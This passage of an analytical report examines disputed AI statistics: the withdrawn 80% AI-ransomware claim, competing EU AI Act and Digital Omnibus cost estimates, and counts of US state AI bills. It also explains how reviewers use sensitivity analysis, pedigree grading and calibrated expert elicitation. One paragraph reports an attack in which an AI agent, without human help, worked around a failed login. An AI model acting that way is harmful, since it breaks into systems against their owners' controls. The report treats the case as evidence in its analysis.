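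Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that he and his colleagues were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. But if researchers still need a way to measure AI use, the 80.83% was not a measurement. The paper's table also shows no increase, since applying the same method to each year gives 82.2% for 2023 and 80.8% for 2024.

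### Fitted figure or honest error

Safe Security had an interest in the result, because a company that sells AI-powered software for quantifying cyber risk benefits when customers believe that AI is behind most attacks. *Why AI Governance Needs Quantitative Risk Management at Its Core* (Copeland, 2025) advertises the company's product. The working paper recommends automated, AI-driven risk quantification to defenders and cites a Safe Security blog post in support.

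This is a reason to check the figure carefully, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose the number to fit a conclusion. Dated drafts would be much stronger evidence if they showed, for example, that the authors first looked for AI in individual attacks, found a low share, and only then decided to count every attack by a gang. So would a spreadsheet with several definitions, if the authors had published only the most alarming result. The critics' complaints are about the published paper and include no such evidence. The paper gives no range, but authors also leave out ranges through carelessness.

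The mistakes did not all favour a higher figure. Counting whole gangs and leaving most other gangs out of the total both raised the figure, but the authors could have reported 100% by including Play and Medusa, which they called AI-associated elsewhere. They also swapped the numbers for two gangs, ALPHV and BlackBasta, between the text and the table beside it, which did not change the total. These details suggest carelessness more than design, though someone who wanted a believable number might also have preferred 80% to 100%.

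The paper's figure is quantification theater by both tests, whatever the intent behind it. Readers can redo the division but can't recover the judgments that classified eight gangs as using AI and two as not. The figure also had little effect on the paper's advice. The paper recommends automatic software updates, constant monitoring and better information for executives, which would also be sensible if AI were involved in 8% of attacks.

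### Where the claim survived

The wording had already become stronger before the withdrawal. The paper's most careful sentence attributes 80.83% of attacks to gangs "utilizing AI", a claim that would be true even if each gang had used AI only once and not in an attack. The paper's title calls the attacks "AI-Driven". Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* goes further and says AI is "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations".

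Copies of the claim remained online after the paper's withdrawal. MIT Sloan edited its article, but Notaspampeanas still reproduces the original version in *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, with no notice of the withdrawal. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) writes that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rests on comprehensive data. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* also gives the figure, although TechRadar later reported the withdrawal.

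These are older pages that still present the claim, not new citations by people who knew about the withdrawal, but they have much the same effect on a reader who finds one through a search. Removing the paper also made the claim harder to check, because the tables that show the error are now easiest to find in an archived copy.

Later writers have been more careful. Advania's *The rise of AI in cyber threats* mentions the criticism and concludes that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar work and to make crime easier for beginners. But it describes the 80% as a claim about generative AI, although the paper's definition was broader, and it dates the report to September 2025 instead of April.

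### Evidence from 2026

Ransomware reached record levels in the third quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research. The record doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the number of attacks can also rise when new gangs form or more victims pay. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 technology and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack. It found that exploited software flaws, the most common root cause for the previous three years, no longer ranked first. Surveys like this can show how attackers got in, but a victim usually can't tell whether AI wrote a phishing email or helped find a flaw.

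Individual cases show what is possible. SoftwareSeni's *AI-Powered Cybersecurity and the Offence-Defence Arms Race* describes JADEPUFFER, an attack in which an AI agent reportedly failed to log in, worked out why, and tried a successful alternative within 31 seconds, without human help. SoftwareSeni is a software company that did not investigate the attack, so its account is weak evidence for the details. Early reports of this kind can be mistaken. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains that in 2025 security analysts mistook an AI-powered laboratory prototype from New York University for real malware.

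AI developers are better placed to see how criminals use their models. In 2026 Anthropic described a method for scoring misuse that separates the threat posed by the user from the model's contribution to the harm. The 80 percent claim didn't make this distinction. It credited AI with everything a gang did. But Anthropic's method produces a composite score that has some of the same weaknesses as other severity scores, and it relies on Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the user's technical skill. Anthropic also can't see attacks that involve other companies' models or no AI, so its records can't show what share of all ransomware attacks use AI.

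The true share may have risen considerably since the critics wrote in 2025, because AI systems have become much more capable. Companies that investigate attacks could estimate it by recording for each case whether they confirmed AI use, ruled it out or could not tell. If they confirmed it in 30 of 400 cases and could not tell in another 150, the share among the 400 would be between 7.5% and 45%. That range is wide, but readers would know what the investigators had counted and how much they could not determine.

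## Rival cost estimates in fights over AI regulation

When governments propose AI rules, each side usually has its own cost estimate. Critics of the 80 percent ransomware claim, by contrast, showed that it had no sound basis but had no rival figure to offer. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. The European Commission, which had drafted the act, expected businesses to pay between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. The Center and the Commission could both draw on the same background study.

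### The cost of one AI system

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess students. The Commission hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate what such duties would cost. The resulting report, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), takes as its unit one AI system worth €170,000. Its researchers listed the tasks a company would have to do each year to meet five requirements, and arrived at 20,581.5 minutes of work. At €32 an hour, that costs €10,977. They added €5,000 for security testing, €500 for purchases and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time:

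€10,977 + €5,000 + €500 + €12,800 = €29,277,

or 17.22% of the system's value.

The half-minute is false precision. The researchers wrote that human oversight was too uncertain to fit easily into their tables, but they still priced it at €7,764. Most experts at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and doubling that rate for the listed tasks alone would raise the cost to about 24% of the system's value.

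To estimate a total for Europe, the researchers took forecasts of the AI market from two research firms and assumed the EU's share would be 22%. On the higher forecast, EU spending on AI would grow from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. On the lower one, it would grow from €5.4 billion to €31.7 billion. They divided each year's spending by €170,000 to get the number of systems, then multiplied by the cost per system. The higher forecast adds up to €182 billion over the five years, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion.

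This matches the total Mueller announced for the Center for Data Innovation in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation applies the full cost to every AI system in Europe.

### The reply from the study's authors

In September 2021 CEPS, the think tank behind the study, published a rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It mainly objected that the costly duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10% of the total. It also objected that the 17% figure is for a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Most companies test whether their AI is accurate before they sell it, so the law doesn't add the cost of that testing.

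The study's yearly tables make it possible to change one assumption at a time.

| Market forecast | Share of AI covered | Existing practice deducted | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| Higher | 100% | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| Higher | 35% | Yes | €8.5 billion |
| Higher | 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |
| Lower | 10% | Yes | €1.0 billion |

The estimates differ mainly because they assume that the rules cover different shares of AI. Cutting that share from 100% to 10% divides the cost by ten, while the choice of forecast changes the cost by a factor of 2.3 and the deduction for existing practice by a factor of 1.3.

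Mueller defended the estimate by adding up the economic output of the sectors that the act mentions, such as education and health, which came to as much as 35% of the European economy. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission replied that the act covers particular uses within those sectors. For example, a system that grades exams would be high-risk, but one that plans a school's bus routes would not. Even if Mueller was right about the 35%, the total would be €11 billion before any deduction, about a third of the published figure.

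Mueller had better grounds for calling the Commission's 10% arbitrary, because the study states that the true proportion is unknown. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quoted that sentence in his own criticism of the official assessment. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), published by the Center's parent organisation, ITIF, Mueller agreed that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

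Researchers have since tried to measure that fraction. In 2023 a German initiative, appliedAI, examined 106 business systems and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. If those shares held for spending across Europe, the five-year cost would lie between €4.4 billion and €14 billion. A later study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, sorted more than 2,400 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups into the act's risk categories. These counts don't show what share of spending is high-risk, because a medical system may cost far more than a chatbot.

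The deduction for existing practice is also partly guesswork. The study assumed that the computing industry already did half of what the law would require, and that other industries did less in proportion to how much data they used. It then assumed that the other industries would catch up, which raised the average saving from 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. Mueller replied that if companies already do these things, there is less need for the law. The Commission answered that the protection of people's rights should not depend on companies' goodwill. Both points have some force, but an estimate that excludes the cost of tests companies would run anyway should not count the accidents those tests prevent as a benefit of the law.

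Other omissions make the totals too low, and correcting them could raise the €2.4 billion considerably. The totals in the table exclude certification, which the study estimated at €16,800 to €23,000 per system. The calculation also leaves out systems that companies bought in earlier years, although the estimated cost per system recurs every year.

The study assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but it entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026. Companies may have spent money preparing, but the duties behind the €31 billion estimate did not apply to anyone during the five years the estimate covers.

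### The Commission's lower figure

The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, far below the study's 17%, or 11% after the deduction for existing practice in 2025. It also assumed that between 5% and 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Taking 15% of the study's higher market forecast for 2025 and multiplying it by 5% gives €497 million, which matches the top of the Commission's range, so the range probably describes one year. The study's figure for that year, with 10% of systems covered, was €347 million to €726 million.

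The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a committee inside the European Commission, reviewed two drafts of the AI Act's impact assessment. It rejected the first in December 2020, partly because the draft did not show how large the costs would be for the regulated AI. It approved the second but complained that the Commission had not justified its cost levels or given their sources, and asked it to explain where and why they departed from the supporting study. Both opinions appear in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, found that the Commission had left out some categories of cost that the study included.

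The Commission gave no figure for the law's benefits. It called the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights "not quantifiable" and said greater trust was not directly quantifiable. That is more honest than inventing a figure, but it leaves readers with no estimate of benefits to compare with the cost. Mueller's estimate also omits the benefits, and it excludes economic harms that he expected but did not quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

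### A worst case for small companies

Mueller also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The figure appears to be the sum of the study's highest estimate for creating a quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own work), about €330,000, and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. The estimate came from a medical software expert describing a company with 100 employees. A company that already has such a system would pay much less.

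On the other side, *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, repeats the Commission's finding that most small and medium-sized companies would not be affected. Both statements can be true. If 19 of every 20 companies owe nothing and the other owes €400,000, most are unaffected, the worst case is €400,000, and the average is €20,000.

How large a cost looks also depends on what it is compared with. Mueller wrote that €400,000 would consume about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. The same sum is 4% of that business's turnover, and would be 0.8% of the cost of a €50 million AI model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) similarly expresses compliance costs as a share of the total investment in a large model. Most of the €400,000 is a one-off expense, so comparing it with a single year's profit makes it look like a recurring cost.

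These numbers were still in use five years later. In March 2026 Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued for looser rules on AI in machines and medical devices. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) kept the old total in its headline and repeated the figure of 40% of profits. The text doesn't explain the €31 billion, and it gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act as €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, it would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion. The 2021 study also gives a figure of €3.3 billion, but as the highest cost for the whole world in 2025, with 10% of systems covered. The match may be a coincidence, since the article doesn't explain how DIGITALEUROPE made its estimate.

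Bonefeld-Dahl also put a small company's initial costs at up to €600,000. According to a footnote, this consists of €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 of *annual* operating costs. The article then adds as much as €150,000 a year, so it may count some operating costs twice.

### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

The Commission changed sides in the argument over cost in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen or delay parts of the EU's rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. It now had a reason to show how much those rules cost. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) found a more exact figure, €6,055 million, in the supporting documents. The two figures are compatible because the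 larger one includes about €1 billion for public authorities.

In the announcement, the European Commission also said that digital "business wallets", a tool for handling official documents, could save another €150 billion a year. It said elsewhere that this would happen only if all companies adopted them. If savings were proportional to adoption, adoption by a fifth of companies would save €30 billion a year.

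Officials calculated the €5 billion by adding up the savings from the amendments whose effects they could quantify. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) objects that they called this a cost-benefit analysis but counted no costs. Under one amendment, companies would no longer have to register certain AI systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission put the saving at €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, or €5,500 a year for each of the 27 member states. If authorities in each country had to spend more than that to find the unregistered systems, the amendment would cost the public more than it saved companies.

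A larger saving, €222.75 million a year, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies would save this money only if they stopped the training. Governments would be expected to encourage training instead, which would also cost money. Eunews (2025) reported a saving of at least €225 million a year but attributed it to simpler technical documents for smaller companies. These may be two savings of similar size or the same saving described in two ways, and a reader would need to know which in order to challenge the assumptions.

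The Commission was more careful about data protection. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), it concedes that it cannot back the savings it expects from changing those rules with precise figures, and describes them in words. It argues that the amendments are technical and preserve existing protections. The EU's data protection authorities disputed this, warning that a narrower definition of personal data would create legal uncertainty. Even German industry associations objected that some of the changes would make compliance more complicated. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission had prepared the package, according to The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025).

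The Commission had a political reason to count only savings. It had promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all companies, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, before 2030. A gross saving counts towards that target even if it causes a larger loss elsewhere. Voss noticed a similar omission in the Commission's earlier assessment of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Commission calculated what companies would save by following one European law instead of many national ones, but not what they would spend to comply with it.

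Despite the dispute over the estimates, EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

### A thousand state bills

Opponents of state AI laws in the United States have relied on the number of bills as much as on costs. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the White House justified partly by citing more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures.

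The count of more than 1,000 state AI bills includes bills that never pass and bills that place no requirements on AI companies. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills"* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 40% were not really about AI and that about 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers. That would leave roughly 60 bills. He also estimated that about 80% of state AI bills fail, which would reduce the 60 to a dozen new laws across the country. The National Conference of State Legislatures, using a much broader definition, counted around 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025.

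Adler's narrower count is also incomplete, because it leaves out state laws that bind the hospitals, employers and banks that use AI. A small number of laws can still be expensive. One strict law in California could cost developers more money than 50 resolutions that set up study groups.

Supporters of a single national rule can cite a dollar estimate about privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for Data Innovation's parent, calculated that separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. It counted the costs that each state's law would impose on companies in other states, and assumed the worst case, in which all 50 states pass one. The estimate leaves out the value of the privacy that people would gain. It is also weak evidence about the cost of AI laws, which may apply to far fewer companies.

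Opponents of the ban also used a disputed figure. A Senate version would have made some federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws. Its sponsors said that only a new $500 million fund was at stake, while critics warned that states could lose access to the whole $42.45 billion programme. The critics' figure was about 85 times larger because the two sides read the clause differently, not because either had miscalculated.

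Estimates of harm can be just as selective. Supporters of regulation can cite a 2024 projection by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all reported internet crime in 2023, so it presumably includes a lot of fraud that did not need AI. The projection also doesn't estimate how much fraud a law would prevent. If a law stopped a tenth of the projected $27.7 billion increase, the benefit would be about $2.8 billion a year, before subtracting the law's cost. The benefit could be smaller if criminals abroad ignored the law or if banks would have reduced the losses anyway.

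### Four correct answers about one rule

Advocates can disagree about what regulation costs without anyone miscalculating. Suppose a safety rule requires tests that cost companies €200 million a year. The companies would have spent €80 million of that anyway, and the additional tests prevent €150 million of harm.

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The required tests cost €200 million | All spending on the tests | Gross cost |
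| The rule costs €120 million | €200 million − €80 million | Added cost |
| The rule prevents €150 million of harm | Harm without the rule − harm with it | Gross benefit |
| Society gains €30 million | €150 million − €120 million | Net benefit |

Opponents of the rule will quote the first row, and supporters will quote the third. The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to adopt the rule, but it is also the easiest to attack because it depends on both sides' estimates. It can also obscure the fact that the companies that pay may not be the people who benefit.

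The choice of what to compare the rule with matters as much as correct subtraction. The rule looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but it would look poor beside a voluntary code that prevented €140 million of the harm for €50 million, a net gain of €90 million.

### How advance estimates have turned out

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared advance cost estimates with actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety. The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

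The study's finding that officials overestimated total costs seems to give only limited support to people who dismiss warnings about the cost of regulation. For rules from the two main US agencies in the study, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate. When they were wrong, they were about as likely to be too low as too high. The totals were too high largely because officials misjudged how much each rule would change. They had trouble predicting what companies would do without the rule, and some companies did not fully comply. A rule that changes less than expected also brings fewer benefits. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 and underestimated it for 14.

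The dispute over the EU AI Act fits this pattern, since the number of systems covered matters much more than the cost of each. The comparison is limited to rules for which someone later collected data. Most of the advance estimates came from government agencies, so it doesn't show how accurate lobby groups are. Some lobby groups rely on very little evidence. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), for example, based its findings about the act's effect on business on interviews with nine companies that the group had chosen itself.

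Official procedures are meant to limit this kind of selection. The Commission tells officials, in guidance quoted by the Jacques Delors Centre, to assess benefits and indirect costs whenever they estimate savings. A good assessment also describes what would happen without the law and compares several options. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a report on possible British rules, does both, comparing a central AI regulator and changes to existing regulation with a baseline that has neither.

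These procedures work only when officials follow them. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board forced the Commission to rewrite its assessment of the AI Act, but let the second version proceed even though the sources of the costs were still missing. For the Omnibus, the Commission argued that its amendments were too technical to need a full impact assessment. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a European Parliament committee, finds that the package contains both administrative simplification and more substantive changes to safeguards.

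The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. If companies have registered their systems by then, it could replace the assumed 10% with a count. The Omnibus proposed to drop the duty to register systems that are in the listed high-risk areas but that companies judge to be exempt, for an estimated saving of €148,500 a year. Those records would help show how much of the AI in those areas is high-risk, which was the main point in dispute between Mueller and the Commission.

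## How reviewers find the judgment inside a risk model

The €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act depended mainly on one input, the share of AI systems that the law would cover, and it took a public quarrel to bring that out. Reviewers have methods for finding such an input sooner, and a small invented model is enough to show how they work. Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly harm from one kind of AI-assisted fraud as

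190 attempts × 2.3% chance of success × $1 million per success = $4.37 million.

The analyst took the number of attempts from police records and the loss from insurance claims, and asked three colleagues to guess the chance of success. The published report gives only the $4.37 million.

### From three inputs to one range

A reviewer starts by asking how wrong each input could be. The analyst is 90% sure that the true number of attempts is within a factor of 2 of the estimate, the chance of success within a factor of 10, and the loss within a factor of 3. Multiplying the three factors gives 60, and a range for the harm of $0.07 million to $262 million. The harm reaches those extremes only if all three inputs are off by the full amount in the same direction, and independent errors usually cancel in part.

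Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the reviewer can combine the errors as a scientist combines independent errors of measurement, by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 3)²) = √(0.48 + 5.30 + 1.21) = 2.64.

Since e^2.64 is about 14, the product is uncertain by a factor of 14 either way, and its 90% range runs from about $0.3 million to $61 million. Most of this uncertainty comes from the chance of success, whose square of 5.30 is about three quarters of the total of 6.99.

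| Input | Estimate | 90% range | Harm if only this input varies | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 190 | 95 to 380 | $2.2 million to $8.7 million | 7% |
| Chance of success | 2.3% | 0.23% to 23% | $0.4 million to $44 million | 76% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $0.33 million to $3 million | $1.5 million to $13 million | 17% |

If the analyst learned the exact number of attempts, the range would still run from $0.3 million to $56 million. Learning the exact chance of success would narrow it to between $1.2 million and $16 million. Another month with the police records would therefore do little to narrow the range.

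A fairer version of the published figure would be "about $4 million a year, with a 90% range of $0.3 million to $60 million, mainly because we are guessing how often the fraud succeeds". The $4 million is a median, and the high outcomes lie much further from it than the low ones. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the mean is about $15 million. An insurer needs the mean to set a premium, so the original figure would be too low for that purpose by a factor of more than three, even though its arithmetic is correct.

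The range also assumes that the errors are independent. If a better AI model would raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, the true range is wider, as with Carlsmith's six steps.

### Varying one input, or all of them

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes the most popular method, which is to vary one input while holding the others at their central values. The fourth column of the table shows the results of this method. Its highest figure is $44 million, well below the top of the combined range, because the method never sets two inputs high at the same time.

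The method also hides interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Doubling the number of attempts adds $4.37 million when 2.3% of them succeed, but $43.7 million when 23% do. A reviewer who varies the number of attempts only at the central success rate will conclude that it hardly matters.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses a cube to explain the problem with changing one input at a time. The cube's three dimensions represent the ranges of three inputs, and each point inside is a combination of values. Starting from the centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point it tests lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which takes up about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space.

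A variance-based analysis varies every input at once and then divides up the spread of the results. Each input's share is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the reviewer learned that input's true value. To find the share for the chance of success, the reviewer fixes that chance at one value, averages the harm over many random values of the other two inputs, and repeats this for many different chances. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance.

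On the logarithmic scale, this gives the 76% in the table. In dollars, the chance of success accounts for about 47% by itself, the loss for 8% and the attempts for 3%. The other 42% comes from interactions, nearly all of which involve the chance of success. The reviewer would investigate the chance of success first on either scale, but a report that quotes such a share should state which scale it uses.

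Saltelli and colleagues write that running a model across its whole range also usually exposes errors in it. Outsiders found the AI 2027 errors in a similar way, by running the public code with inputs its authors hadn't tried.

Sensitivity analysis cannot test an assumption that the analyst holds fixed. The original AI 2027 simulation made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, so a sensitivity analysis of its inputs would have attributed none of the variation in its results to that choice. Even when the analyst does vary an input, the range tested may exclude the true value. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) retell the case of Yucca Mountain, where the US government planned to store nuclear waste. The safety model assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine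 isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which implied a rate of about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the assumed range.

### Who built the model, and what it omits

The 2012 paper proposes "sensitivity auditing", which extends the review from a model's inputs to the people and purposes behind it. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version as a checklist of seven rules. One rule calls for a thorough sensitivity analysis. Under the others, the auditor looks for mathematics used as rhetoric and for hidden assumptions, checks whether the uncertainty is understated or exaggerated, finds the fragile assumptions before critics do, insists on openness, and asks whether the model answers the right question.

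Reviewers who apply the checklist to the fraud model find points that varying its three inputs would not reveal. The losses come from insurance claims, so the model leaves out people without insurance. If uninsured losses total half as much as insured losses, the central estimate rises to $6.6 million. The model also leaves out the fraud that AI helps banks stop. An auditor would want to know who paid for the work, since a seller of security software and an AI developer would probably leave out different things.

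The auditor should also ask how the analyst chose the ranges. Narrowing the uncertainty in the chance of success from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 would shrink the range of results to between $1 million and $19 million. The narrower range looks far more useful in a report, although the analyst has learned nothing. Analysts can also mislead by exaggerating the uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues cite an account of how American industry magnified doubts about the toxic metal beryllium to hold off stricter exposure limits.

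One real example of the audit concerns PISA, the tests the OECD uses to rank school systems by how well their 15-year-olds do. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that the organisers report only the standard error of each country's score, which leaves out other sources of error, such as which pupils a country excludes or which ones stay away. A fuller analysis might rank a country "between five and twenty" instead of in one exact place. They also question, apart from any error in the scores, whether one international standard can measure what different countries want from their schools.

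### A grade for where each number came from

In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation that records a number's history alongside its value. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In the fraud model, the entry for the chance of success would have the numeral 2.3, the unit "% of attempts", a spread of a factor of 10 and an assessment such as "rough guess". The pedigree is a set of grades for how people produced the number. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains that assessment and pedigree cover unreliability and ignorance, which a statistical error range leaves out.

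Each pedigree criterion has a five-point scale, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The criteria vary with the kind of claim but can include how closely the data match the quantity of interest, how much evidence there is, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone has independently checked the result. Grades for the fraud model might look like this.

| Input | Match | Evidence | Method | Independent check |
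|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss per success | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Averaging these grades would repeat the mistake of AIVSS, which does arithmetic on ranks. The grades are more useful when read beside the sensitivity results. The chance of success has the most influence on the answer and the worst pedigree, so it needs the most scrutiny. The count of attempts is also flawed, since victims don't report every attempt, but it contributes only 7% of the uncertainty.

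The same combination appeared in a Dutch study of power lines. Around 2000, the government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead lines would cause if the statistical link between them were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, added to a national total of about 110. According to Saltelli and colleagues, later reviewers found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of them implicit, and held a workshop to rank and grade them. The assumptions with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest pedigree. The main one was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. Giving that assumption a 50% chance of being true would halve the expected number of extra cases to between 0.2 and 0.25 a year.

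The workshop also found that the most problematic assumptions were in figures the institute had borrowed from other fields for its model, such as the relative risks from earlier medical studies. A reviewer who checks only the institute's own calculations would miss them.

### Testing the experts

The fraud model's weakest input came from three colleagues, and the analyst had no evidence that any of them was good at such guesses. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the Classical Model to get that evidence. Each expert answers the questions of interest, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.

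Cooke scores the experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall inside and outside an expert's ranges about as often as they should. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well by making every range very wide. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores.

Suppose one of the three colleagues gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions, and only four contain the true answer. If the ranges were as reliable as the colleague believes, a result that bad would occur about once in 7,000 attempts. That colleague's guess about fraud would get almost no weight, however senior or confident they were. Overconfidence is common. *Expert Elicitation* reports that in 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

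*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extends this evidence to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The medians of 48 experts averaged 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200.

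Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can produce an even worse result. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining their distributions keeps both possibilities.

Cooke and colleagues describe the benefit of performance weights as a 65% reduction in error, but their calculation supports a reduction of 39%. Errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as errors from the weighted distributions. Combining the distributions with equal weights reduced the error by 32%, so most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions, which needs no calibration questions.

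In a stricter test, researchers set the experts' weights using about 80% of a study's calibration questions and score the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges, though with slightly lower statistical accuracy. This is good evidence that the method works, but its inventor led the analysis, and the test uses only calibration questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that researchers can rarely check the method's predictions for the questions a study was about.

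AI widens that gap. An organiser could ask security experts how many employees will click on AI-written emails in a trial next month, or how a new model will score on an unpublished test. Those questions would probably help to choose experts for the fraud model, because the chance of success in that model concerns something that happens often. They would help much less in choosing people to judge the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who did well on early questions did not lean towards either high or low estimates of extinction risk.

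Calibration questions about AI also go out of date quickly, and good ones take time to write. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding" even in ordinary use. SaferAI gave its nine human experts equal weight, so an expert who had overlooked the baseline counted as much as one who hadn't.

### Second teams and written assumptions

Reviewers can also expose judgment by having a separate team model the same risk. Lo Piano and colleagues note that different teams given the same data can reach different results. If a second team starts from total fraud losses and estimates AI's share, it might get $30 million instead of $4.37 million, and the two teams would then have to find out why. Agreement between the teams would be reassuring only if the second team hadn't reused the 2.3%.

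Teams that disagree about the total may still agree about what to do. Suppose one safeguard halves the chance of success and another cuts the loss per success by a quarter. The first team would expect the safeguards to save $2.2 million and $1.1 million, and the second team might expect $15 million and $7.5 million. Both would choose the first safeguard. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement can matter more for a decision than the accuracy of either total. But it wouldn't settle whether the first safeguard is worth $5 million.

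Workshop participants were drawn to the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research and compares results from many independent models. They also saw a danger in copying it, because the panel works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to push down estimates of their own risks.

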